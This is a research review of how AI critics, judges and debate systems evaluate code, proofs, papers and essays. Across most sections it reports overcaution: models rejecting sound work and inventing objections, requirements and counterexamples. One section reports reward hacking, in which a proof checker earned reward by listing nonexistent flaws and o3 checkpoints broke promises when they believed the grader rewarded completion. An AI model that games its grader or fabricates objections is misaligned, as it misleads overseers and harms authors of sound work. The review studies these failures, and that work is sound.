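A more direct test is to give a model the same work under different instructions. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SoundnessBench* with 1,099 research proposals extracted from ICLR submissions. They removed the results and asked 12 models whether each proposal was methodologically sound. The original reviewers had scored 641 of the papers high on soundness and 458 low.

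The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The "aggressive" one told the model to default to low soundness unless the idea and experimental design were clearly strong and well justified. The change had a large effect:

| Model | False rejections, standard | False rejections, aggressive | Missed flaws, standard | Missed flaws, aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 models | 8.2% | 63.8% | 74.0% | 19.9% |
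| GPT-5.4 | 25.4% | 100% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8% | 33.6% | 71.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 23.9% | 98.0% | 60.7% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved most of the weak proposals, which helps explain why designers ask for harsher critics. The aggressive prompt corrected much of this by making the models reject far more proposals, both weak and sound. On average, the models were about 3.2 times as likely to reject a weak proposal as a sound one under the standard prompt, but only about 1.3 times as likely under the aggressive prompt.

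GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so its verdict no longer carried any information. Yet it could recognise serious flaws. In a test where it was still free to approve, its approval rate dropped from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues inserted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals.

Harsher wording had a benefit for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 had approved sound proposals 1.4 times as often as weak ones, and the ratio rose to 2.4 with the harsher wording. Its approvals became better evidence of soundness, but its rejections became weaker evidence of a flaw, and it rejected a third of the sound proposals. Someone who wants to screen out bad proposals cheaply might accept that trade-off, but people whose sound proposals were rejected would not.

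The reference labels are imperfect because the ICLR reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. Measured against these researchers' judgments, the average false rejection rate still rose from about 9% to 67%.

The experiment measured verdicts, not individual objections. The models had to justify each verdict before giving it, so every false rejection should have come with reasons, but the researchers did not count how many of those reasons were invented. Some models may also have treated the default as an order about which label to give.

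The same difficulty affects an experiment that pushed models the other way. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked models to look for "code smells", which are signs of poor design. They compared a neutral request with three that asserted the code was clean, and these three changed up to 72% of the verdicts. But all three also asked the model to assign a severity of "none", so some of the changes may only show that the models followed that instruction.

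Pressure to object matters less when a model already objects to nearly everything. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that most models already had very high false-alarm rates on repaired code under neutral wording, and that telling them bugs were present barely raised those rates. However, about a quarter of the alerts sampled in the study pointed to real bugs. Jin and Chen found more false rejections when their prompts also asked for an explanation, so even a neutral request for more detail can have an effect.

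However, longer instructions don't necessarily produce many false objections. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 30 recent papers and had AI reviewers assess both the altered and unaltered versions. Three models received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the planted errors with the short prompt and 37% with the long one. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 37% to 53%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 61%.

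Most of the 12 reviewing systems in the study had false-positive rates below 10% on the unaltered papers, although the rate varied with the prompt and the model. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear claims of error, so these rates leave out tentative complaints. Still, the results suggest that designers can ask for a thorough review without telling the critic to assume the work is bad.

None of these experiments compares "find the flaws" with a request that accepts an empty list, using matched pairs and checking every objection.

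### Can training teach a critic to please its judge?

Even if a critic's prompt is neutral, its training may favour objections. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards a critic for reporting flaws but doesn't check that they are real, the critic can learn to invent flaws without reasoning about the grader. DeepSeek found a related loophole while developing DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs. A proof checker could earn full reward by giving a proof the right score, even if the flaws it listed did not exist.

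A model may also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and supply it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

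An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. On a set of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side with the grader over users or developers more often on style.

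Højmark and colleagues did not study critics, and they tested unfinished versions of models. Their results make it plausible that a heavily trained model would invent objections if it believed that its grader would reward them, but they don't show that any critic does so. Their method could test this by training one copy of a critic on documents about a grader that counts every reported flaw, and another on documents about a grader that counts only confirmed flaws. If the first copy reported more flaws in the correct `pass_rate`, its beliefs about the grader would be the cause.

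## How often do reviewing models reject sound work?

Language models reject sound work at rates from about 2% to more than 90%, even when nobody asks them to find flaws. The rate depends on the model, the kind of work and the wording of the question. Most of the good measurements come from studies of code and use matched pairs.

### Why a test needs sound work as well

A critic that rejects everything would get full marks on a test containing only flawed work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each AI reviewer found. The best single system found 71 and the worst found 30. Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unclear whether the best system was more discerning or just raised more objections.

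Matched pairs fix this because the sound and flawed versions share one requirement. A hard task or a vague requirement affects both equally, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the flaw or from chance. Matched pairs can also reveal that a reviewer doesn't respond to the flaw at all. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compared reviews of original papers with reviews of copies that contained faulty reasoning, and the scores from several automatic reviewers did not differ significantly between the two.

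### Correct Python programs

Jin and Chen took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public test sets, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. The models saw the requirement and one program, and could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. A second asked for the same verdict, followed by a short explanation. The third asked for the verdict and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

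These are the false rejection rates on the two larger test sets:

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, plus explanation | HumanEval, plus fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, plus explanation | MBPP, plus fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
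| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |

GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it was 3.7 times as likely to reject a buggy program as a correct one when it gave only a verdict, but about 1.4 times as likely when it also had to supply a fix. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. Its missed bugs fell from 19 to 0 when it had to explain its verdict, and stayed close to 0 when it also had to supply a fix. In a test with equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, that is about 14 extra false rejections for each bug it no longer missed. If one program in five were buggy, the same rates would give about 56.

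Not all the other models followed this pattern. Asking only for an explanation lowered the false rejection rate for Mistral on all three test sets, for Gemini on two, and slightly for Claude on MBPP. Also asking for a fix raised every model's rate above its verdict-only rate on every test set.

Some of these increases may be noise, though. Jin and Chen ran the third prompt again for a later experiment on filtering out false rejections. In the second run, Gemini's rates were 25.0% on HumanEval, 30.1% on MBPP and 20.0% on QuixBugs, all below its original verdict-only rates. Claude's rate on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 46.0%. Jin and Chen don't explain these changes. The changes suggest that a gap of less than ten points between two prompts means little, but GPT-4o's increases are far larger than that.

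One possible reason the request for a fix matters, even though the model gives its verdict first, is that the third prompt hints at the expected answer. A "yes" ends the task, while a "no" leads to two further steps, so most of the prompt is about what to do with faulty code. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt's wording can signal different review criteria, but they did not test this explanation.

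### The faults that models alleged

The 4,190 false rejections that Jin and Chen sorted by reason came from the two longer prompts. This is the full breakdown:

| Alleged fault | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 589 | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary | 553 | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 492 | 11.7% |
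| Everything else | 538 | 12.8% |

Objections in the largest category often lack a counterexample and are the hardest to check. A false boundary objection to `pass_rate` would be that `>=` should be `>`. Programmers often make this kind of mistake, and Jin and Chen suggest that models may treat the fact that a bug is common as proof that it is present.

Some of these rejections may be defensible. A short requirement can have several reasonable readings, and the reference program follows only one. A model that used another reading would count as wrong, although a human reviewer might have raised the same question.

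The verdicts did not always match their explanations. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Of the 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, 93% were rejections whose explanations read as if the code were fine. Of Gemini's 147 contradictions, 88% were approvals whose explanations described a fault, so a count of verdicts alone would miss some of Gemini's objections.

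### Correct hardware designs

Newer models can do much better. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 matched pairs of hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair had one correct module and one buggy one. Ninety-seven of the buggy modules were real failures by code-writing models, and engineers planted the faults in the other 17. Simulation confirmed the labels. Each model saw a specification and one module, had no tools, and could answer "correct", "buggy" or "abstain".

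Together the models rejected sound work 325 times and missed 59 bugs. Mahmud then repeated the test but prompted the models to reason step by step before giving a verdict, instead of giving a short reason after it.

| Model | False rejections, verdict first | Missed bugs, verdict first | False rejections, reasoning first | Missed bugs, reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
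| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 17.5% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
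| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% | 18.4% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 19.3% | 8.8% |

The models differed widely. When the verdict came first, the four models with the highest false rejection rates made 219 of the 325 false rejections, and Llama alone missed 30 of the 59 bugs. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two of the 114 correct modules. If one module in five were buggy, a module rejected by Haiku would have a 93% chance of containing a bug, compared with 29% for one rejected by GPT-4.1, which is almost the same as for the imaginary eager critic described earlier. Two false rejections are too few to estimate Haiku's rate precisely, but the gap between the models is clear.

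Using a larger model or extended thinking did not always improve results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected more correct modules than the smaller Haiku, and extended thinking did not change Haiku's overall accuracy.

Mahmud read the false rejections and found misunderstandings of Verilog, invented requirements, and objections to legal but newer syntax. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that an intermediate result would lose its upper bits, but Verilog's rules preserve them. Other models objected to timing or reset conventions that the specification didn't cover.

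These errors were mostly systematic. Mahmud asked three models each question five times and took the majority verdict. All five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules, and voting did not improve accuracy. Rerunning a critic to check a mistaken objection will usually produce the same mistake.

The test's results also depend heavily on its labels. Mahmud started with 120 pairs but removed six because their supposed bugs came from quirks of the simulator. Those six pairs had accounted for half of all missed bugs. Among the remaining pairs, one module labeled correct contradicts a diagram in its specification. All 12 models rejected it, so 12 of the 325 false rejections are arguably right.

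Tests that use artificial bugs can also make reviewers look safer than they are. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared the real bugs with artificial ones, each made by a single small change to correct code. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, while false rejections stayed at about 21–22%.

### What changes when the reasoning comes first

Putting the reasoning first helped some of the weakest reviewers most. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, although its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10. Gemma's false rejections fell from 44 to 18 with no increase in missed bugs. Results for the strongest models barely changed.

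The new prompt made two changes, so Mahmud tested each separately on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised average accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Telling the model to trace the logic step by step after the verdict lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Both changes together raised it by 13 points.

Once a model has written "buggy", its later reasoning can't change that verdict. In 15 responses that gave the verdict first, the explanation ended by contradicting it. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, called a module buggy, worked through the logic and concluded that the code was correct. When the reasoning came first, the verdict was correct in all 15 cases.

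Jin and Chen's prompts also put the verdict before the explanation, so their results show the effect of requiring a model to justify a verdict it has already given. They don't show that careful reasoning makes a model reject more sound work.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* offers a possible mechanism. It found that when the model Qwen3-8B checked mathematical solutions and reached the wrong verdict, its written reasoning tended to justify the verdict instead of testing it. The researchers then altered the model's internal state at the paragraph breaks where it moved from one solution step to the next. Pushing that state in one direction made the model better at catching errors but worse at approving correct solutions, and pushing it the other way did the reverse. This suggests that part of the tendency to accept or reject is present before the model writes its reasons.

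### Did correct rejections name the real fault?

A model gets credit for rejecting a buggy module even if it cites a fault the module doesn't have, so Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections. Two judge models compared each explanation with the buggy module, the correct one and the simulation results, and a third model settled disagreements. They judged that 94% of the explanations named the real defect, 50 alleged a false one and 23 were vague. A person checked the 50 false allegations and agreed that 48 were false.

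Llama did worst, rejecting 74% of buggy modules but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with the wrong kind of reset, but neither mentioned the reset and both blamed a piece of valid syntax.

GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules. It was not rejecting code blindly, since it named the real defect in 103 of its 112 correct rejections. A reviewer's skill at explaining real bugs is therefore a poor guide to how it treats sound code. The judges accepted partial descriptions of a defect, so 103 may be slightly too high, but a much lower figure would support the same conclusion.

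Jin and Chen ran a similar check on Python and got a less favourable result. When models correctly rejected buggy programs, more than 90% of their explanations matched the symptom, such as a wrong output, but only 38–75% matched the type of bug. The second figure probably exaggerates how often the models misdiagnosed bugs. In the example they print, a digit-counting loop stops at 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identifies that exact condition, but it counts as a mismatch because it describes the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

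### When reviewers approve too much

AI code reviewers don't always lean towards rejection. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 proposed changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Other AI agents had written the changes, all of which had passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests and a check against the official fixes showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings and could run code.

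Across all settings, the reviewers rejected 27 of 315 correct changes (9%) and approved 290 of 495 wrong ones (59%). Even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong changes. In most of the 27 false rejections, unlike those in the other two studies, the reviewers objected to behaviour that the official fix shares.

Both this study and Mahmud's tested Haiku 5.5. It missed 3.5% of the hardware bugs but 51% to 78% of the wrong Django changes, depending on effort, so its tendency to miss bugs is not fixed.

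Several things might explain the difference. Shen and colleagues chose wrong changes that had already passed one set of tests. Their prompt allowed a rejection only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and treated complaints about style or performance only as feedback. Access to tools may have helped the reviewers discard false suspicions. The labels are also strict, since for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour they got wrong. The study did not vary the prompt or the tools, so it cannot show which of these kept false rejections low.

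### Proofs, papers and other documents

Outside code, the studies are smaller and harder to compare. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested reviewers on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. Over three trials, GPT-5.4 rejected an average of 2.67 valid proofs and accepted an average of 2.33 invalid ones. Sun's system, which expands each step of a proof in detail, accepted no invalid proofs but rejected three valid ones.

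Those three rejections show that a false objection can be hard to tell from a pedantic one. In two of them, the objection was that the proof divided by numbers that the problem's stated conditions allowed to be zero. That is correct as the problem is written, but specialists accept the proof because they assume these numbers are positive.

Proof graders can also be too harsh about as often as they are too generous. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that scored over a point too high in 10.8% of cases and over a point too low in 12.2%.

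Zubeldia and colleagues reported low false-positive rates for models reviewing scientific papers, but these rates measure the share of a reviewer's clear claims of error that were false, not the share of sound papers it rejected. The rate can rise even when the reviewer makes fewer false claims. On machine-learning papers, longer instructions cut GPT-5.5's false claims from 12 to 9 and its total claims from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

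The rate of false objections also varied with their subject. Across the leading systems, 30% of claims about mathematical errors were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. For general problems, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text, 3% of claims were false.

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) found a similar spread when a model checked requirements for engineering projects. The model raised no false alarms when judging whether requirements were correct or appropriate, but its median false alarm rate was 67% when judging whether they conformed to an agreed writing standard.

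In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models checked database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47% of the correct queries as incorrect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the ranking may not be reliable.

### What these rates reveal about the cause

Mahmud's results, like Jin and Chen's, show that some models reject too much sound work even when the prompt doesn't tell them to find flaws. A designer who replaces "find the flaws" with a neutral question may still get many false objections from such a model.

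The questions were not perfectly neutral. Jin and Chen asked for a fix, and Mahmud's prompt warned models not to assume that code was correct just because its syntax was valid. Training may also have rewarded some of these models for finding faults, but neither study could observe this.

These studies can't show how much a find-flaws criterion adds, because neither included one. Ho and colleagues' tests on research proposals give a better idea. Under their aggressive prompt, the harsher wording accounted for about three-quarters of GPT-5.4's false rejections. Under their standard prompt, the model's false-rejection rate was 25%, close to its rates of 29% for hardware and 24% for Sun's proofs. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks and settings differed.

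Asking for flaws doesn't always have this effect. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when the prompt asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini was trained on material about these problems, so the result is weak evidence that such a prompt is harmless.

Models that rarely reject correct work would be best for testing whether a demand for flaws causes false rejections. Haiku 5.5 rejected 2% of the correct hardware modules. If such a demand raised that to 30% on the same modules, it would have caused nearly all of the false rejections. The effect would be much harder to see with GPT-4.1, which already rejected 59%.

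## What do manufactured objections do to a system's decisions?

A manufactured objection does damage only when an agent or person responds to it. The author agent may edit sound work, a judge may lower the work's score, or a person who has read too many false warnings may stop reading warnings.

### Three ways an objection can do harm

Suppose an author agent receives the three complaints about the correct `pass_rate` and tries to satisfy them all. It adds a second check for an empty list to address the claimed crash, which is harmless clutter. It also makes the function stop with an error when a mark is above 100, to address the missing range check. The function now returns no pass rate for a class in which one student earned bonus marks and scored 105, although it handled that class correctly before the review.

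A review by an eager critic is more likely to do net harm when less of the work was flawed to begin with. The imaginary eager critic objected to 19 of 20 flawed pieces and 48 of 80 sound ones. If the author repairs all 19 flawed pieces, the review does net harm only if the author also breaks more than about 40% of the 48 sound ones. Few authors would break that many. But if only 5 pieces in 100 are flawed, the same critic objects to about 57 sound pieces and fewer than 5 flawed ones, and the threshold drops to about 8%.

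Some systems repeat the review until the critic has no objections, so if the critic must always object, the loop never ends. If each round adds one needless edit with a 5% chance of breaking the work, ten rounds will break it about 40% of the time.

Only 19 of the eager critic's 67 objections are real, so a programmer who checks the first ten will find that about seven are false. A programmer who then ignores the rest because of these false rejections will also miss most of the real flaws. None of the experiments below measured this effect. They cover edited documents, lowered scores and swayed judges, and most of them show what adversarial roles do without checking whether the objections were true.

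### When the author agent revises its work

In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) had one model write technical documents and two others criticize them. The first reviewer was prompted as a "devil's advocate" and told to challenge design decisions. The second was a "proposal destroyer" that had to identify scenarios causing crashes or data loss. For every suggestion, the reviewers had to explain why the design would fail without it. If the author model rejected a suggestion, a model ruled on the dispute. The author model revised its document over two rounds.

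The researchers ran each of five tasks five times, and a model scored the results for completeness, technical depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity. This is how the scores changed compared with the same author working alone:

| Task | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Security audit | +27.6% |
| Code generation | +20.8% |
| Architecture design | +15.6% |
| Proposal review | −0.8% |
| Requirements analysis | −7.5% |

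The mean gain on the first three tasks was 21.3%. Zhou and colleagues argue that the author tended to overbuild in these tasks, so pressure to simplify helped. In requirements analysis, which needs full coverage, the same pressure removed necessary parts. One suggestion was to cut a module for real-time sentiment analysis. The completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. Telling the first reviewer to look for missing requirements narrowed the gap, but the reviewed documents still scored below the unreviewed ones.

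The gains in the table are less certain than they appear. The main scorer, DeepSeek v4 Pro, had also written the documents, and it found an overall gain of 10.1%. The second scorer, which had served as the "proposal destroyer", found a gain of only 2.7%. The experiment also had no friendly or neutral reviewers, so some of the improvement may have come from revising each document twice.

Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the objections were true. The AI author's rejections of suggestions led to 212 disputes. Of the rulings, 58% favored the author, 27% were compromises and 15% favored the reviewer. The 58% does not measure how often reviewers invented objections, because DeepSeek rejected the second reviewer's suggestions as the author and then ruled on them. Suggestions that the author accepted went into the document without a ruling.

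The set-up could also have produced false objections by accident. To save money, the system cut each proposal to 3,000 characters before the reviewers saw it, so a reviewer could have complained that something was missing when it was in the part the system had removed.

### When a strict judge sets the score

An objection can change a system's decision about a piece of work even when the work stays the same. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested this with 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles that people had already rated. The summaries had ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the essay ratings to a five-point scale. Two copies of a model scored each text. One was prompted to be a strict judge, which meant assuming that the text had flaws and giving high scores only on clear evidence to the contrary. The other was prompted to be lenient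 and encouraged to recognise strengths. After scoring separately, the two judges read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' revised scores.

The table gives averages over six models. "Error" is the root-mean-square difference from the human ratings, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Who scored the text | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
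| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| One ordinary judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 4.23 | 0.50 |
| Strict and lenient judges, after discussion | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Two neutral judges, after discussion | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |

If a system accepted essays that scored at least 3, the average essay would pass when one ordinary judge scored it but fail after the strict and lenient judges discussed it.

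After discussion, scores were below the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges working alone, which is 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries, so averaging does not explain the drop. The lenient judge moved more than the strict one. With some models, the two reached almost the same score after a single exchange, well below the human ratings.

The prompts may have caused part of this. In the revision rounds for essays, they told the strict judge that it "may" raise scores it had set too low, but told the lenient judge to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The prompts for summaries treated the two judges more evenly, and the final score fell 0.12 below the midpoint, compared with 0.25 for essays. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

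Giving both judges the same neutral prompt restored most of the lost accuracy. For summaries, the error was statistically indistinguishable from that of one ordinary judge, but for essays it stayed somewhat higher. The recovery also varied by model. Gemma 3 12B had a larger error on essays with two neutral judges than with a strict and a lenient one, while the roles had little effect on two other Gemma models. No pair with different models in the two roles matched the best single judge.

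The effect of a strict judge depends on how the system uses its scores. Working alone, the strict judge ranked the texts about as well as an ordinary judge. A system that picks the best of several essays might therefore lose little by using a strict judge, while a system with a fixed pass mark would reject much more. Discussion between the strict and lenient judges also made the ranking worse.

This experiment measured the effects of roles, but Song and colleagues did not check whether the faults the strict judge named were in the texts. The judge may have invented some, or found real ones that people considered minor.

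### What authors thought of the criticism

People who receive criticism can also say whether it helps. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, asked the writers of 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, to rank three AI reports on their own paper by usefulness. One report came from a single pass by a leading model. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, debate systems that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to do better. The researchers registered their plan in advance, hid which system wrote which report, and gave all the reports the same length and template.

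On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). Paper-workshop had used about thirty times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as the single pass.

The result shows that more argument among agents doesn't necessarily give an author better advice. It doesn't show that the debate systems invented objections, because authors may find a true criticism useless if it is obvious or impossible to act on, and may dislike one that is damaging.

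Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, would have decided differently and put paper-workshop first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real journal referee's report last, while authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first. A developer who used an AI judge to choose between critics could therefore have picked the more expensive system, which authors also found less useful.

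### When debate makes wrong answers look right

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported the opposite failure, in which debate led a judge to accept bad work. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each solved a programming task, and the weaker GPT-5-nano decided whether each solution was correct, so it could accept both, one or neither. The researchers compared three setups. In debate, the two copies argued with each other. In consultancy, each defended its own solution without any exchange between them. In the third setup, the judge saw only the solutions.

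| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Solutions only | 30% |
| Solutions and separate defences | 39% |
| Solutions and a debate | 90% |

When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after separate defences. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one must be right. If so, a weak objection could help a wrong solution, because answering it well makes the solution look tested. They did not check how many objections were invented, so this is a guess.

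The 90% figure may also be too high. A follow-up, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), attributes the increase to faulty requirements and tests. One task asked for a series of values covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that means ten values, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters returned ten and the judge accepted them, which was recorded as a mistake by the judge. An automated audit flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in the original collection, and the February debates had used an early cleaned-up version of that collection.

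The labels were the same in every version, so bad labels could explain the difference between 30% and 90% only if debate was especially good at persuading the judge to accept correct solutions that were labelled as incorrect. The main experiments in the follow-up used other tasks, so the size of the correction is unknown.

Those experiments were more favourable to debate. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of debaters with a weaker judge, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In these pairings, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones.

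In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges often repeated critics' claims without checking them. A judge that doesn't check objections can reject a real one as well as accept an invented one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a program that failed when its input was 0. The critic correctly reported this, but the judge confidently rejected the objection, wrongly stating that the code handled 0 as a special case.

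Elasky and colleagues examined invented objections directly and found that critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, and less often by fabricating objections. The clearest inventions came from a judge prompted to treat the proposer's defence as biased, work through an example, and name a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer. The researchers sampled cases in which both debaters correctly approved an answer and the judge accepted it at first but rejected it after the full debate. In these cases, the judge tended to make up counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and let them override both debaters.

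The researchers selected cases that had already gone wrong, so the sample can't show how often this happens. A simpler prompt without these instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.75 when the judge saw only the proposed answer. When the judge also saw the critic's opinion, the score was about 0.85 with either prompt. A critic that is free to agree may therefore keep an overly suspicious judge from rejecting sound work. However, the simpler prompt lowered the scores of another judge, gpt-oss-20B, partly because that model then made more formatting errors.

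### When agents agree too soon

Removing the adversarial roles and letting the agents cooperate can also lead to bad decisions, though in a different way. Qiu and Gill's critic, for example, dropped its objection to a real bug because the reviewer sounded confident.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* measured how often this happens with multiple-choice questions. It counted how many debates that began with a disagreement, and with at least one agent right, failed to end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated commonsense questions, 86% failed. That figure includes debates that ended with the agents still split, so the agent that was right did not always give up its answer. But agents that echoed others more also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. The two measures overlap, since an agent that copies a wrong answer scores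 high on both.

The pair answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.0% for one copy alone. Adding a judge to choose between the two answers cut the failure rate to 41%. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found that debate between copies of one model amplified errors and often did worse than a single model on hard tests.

Some models rarely change their answers during a debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave committees of newer models 50 questions about political and social issues and told the members to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the committee, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, a member's final answer was the same as its first.

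Hostile wording changed what the agents said much more than what they chose. A judge or a person reading the transcript may therefore see a controversy that did not affect any member's answer. The questions asked for opinions and had no correct answers, so Qian could not test whether the disagreement was justified or whether holding firm was a mistake.

### Which mixture of roles to use

One reason to keep some dissent is that some agents agree too readily. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a panel of 14 AI judges that leaned towards approval. The panel's worst-case error was 14.8% with a majority vote, but fell to 2.8% when four objections were enough to reject an answer.

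That rule depends on judges that rarely object to sound work. If each of the 14 judges wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, independently of the others, at least four will object to about 0.4% of them. If the individual rate is 30%, that share rises to about 64%, while a rule requiring eight objections would reject only about 3%. Judges often share mistakes, so real figures would differ, but a veto designed to correct for lenient judges can reject most sound answers when the judges object too readily.

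*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tested different combinations of eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Groups of only peacemakers tended to do worst. The paper recommends mixing the two types, so that some agents resist pressure while others can still adopt a better answer.

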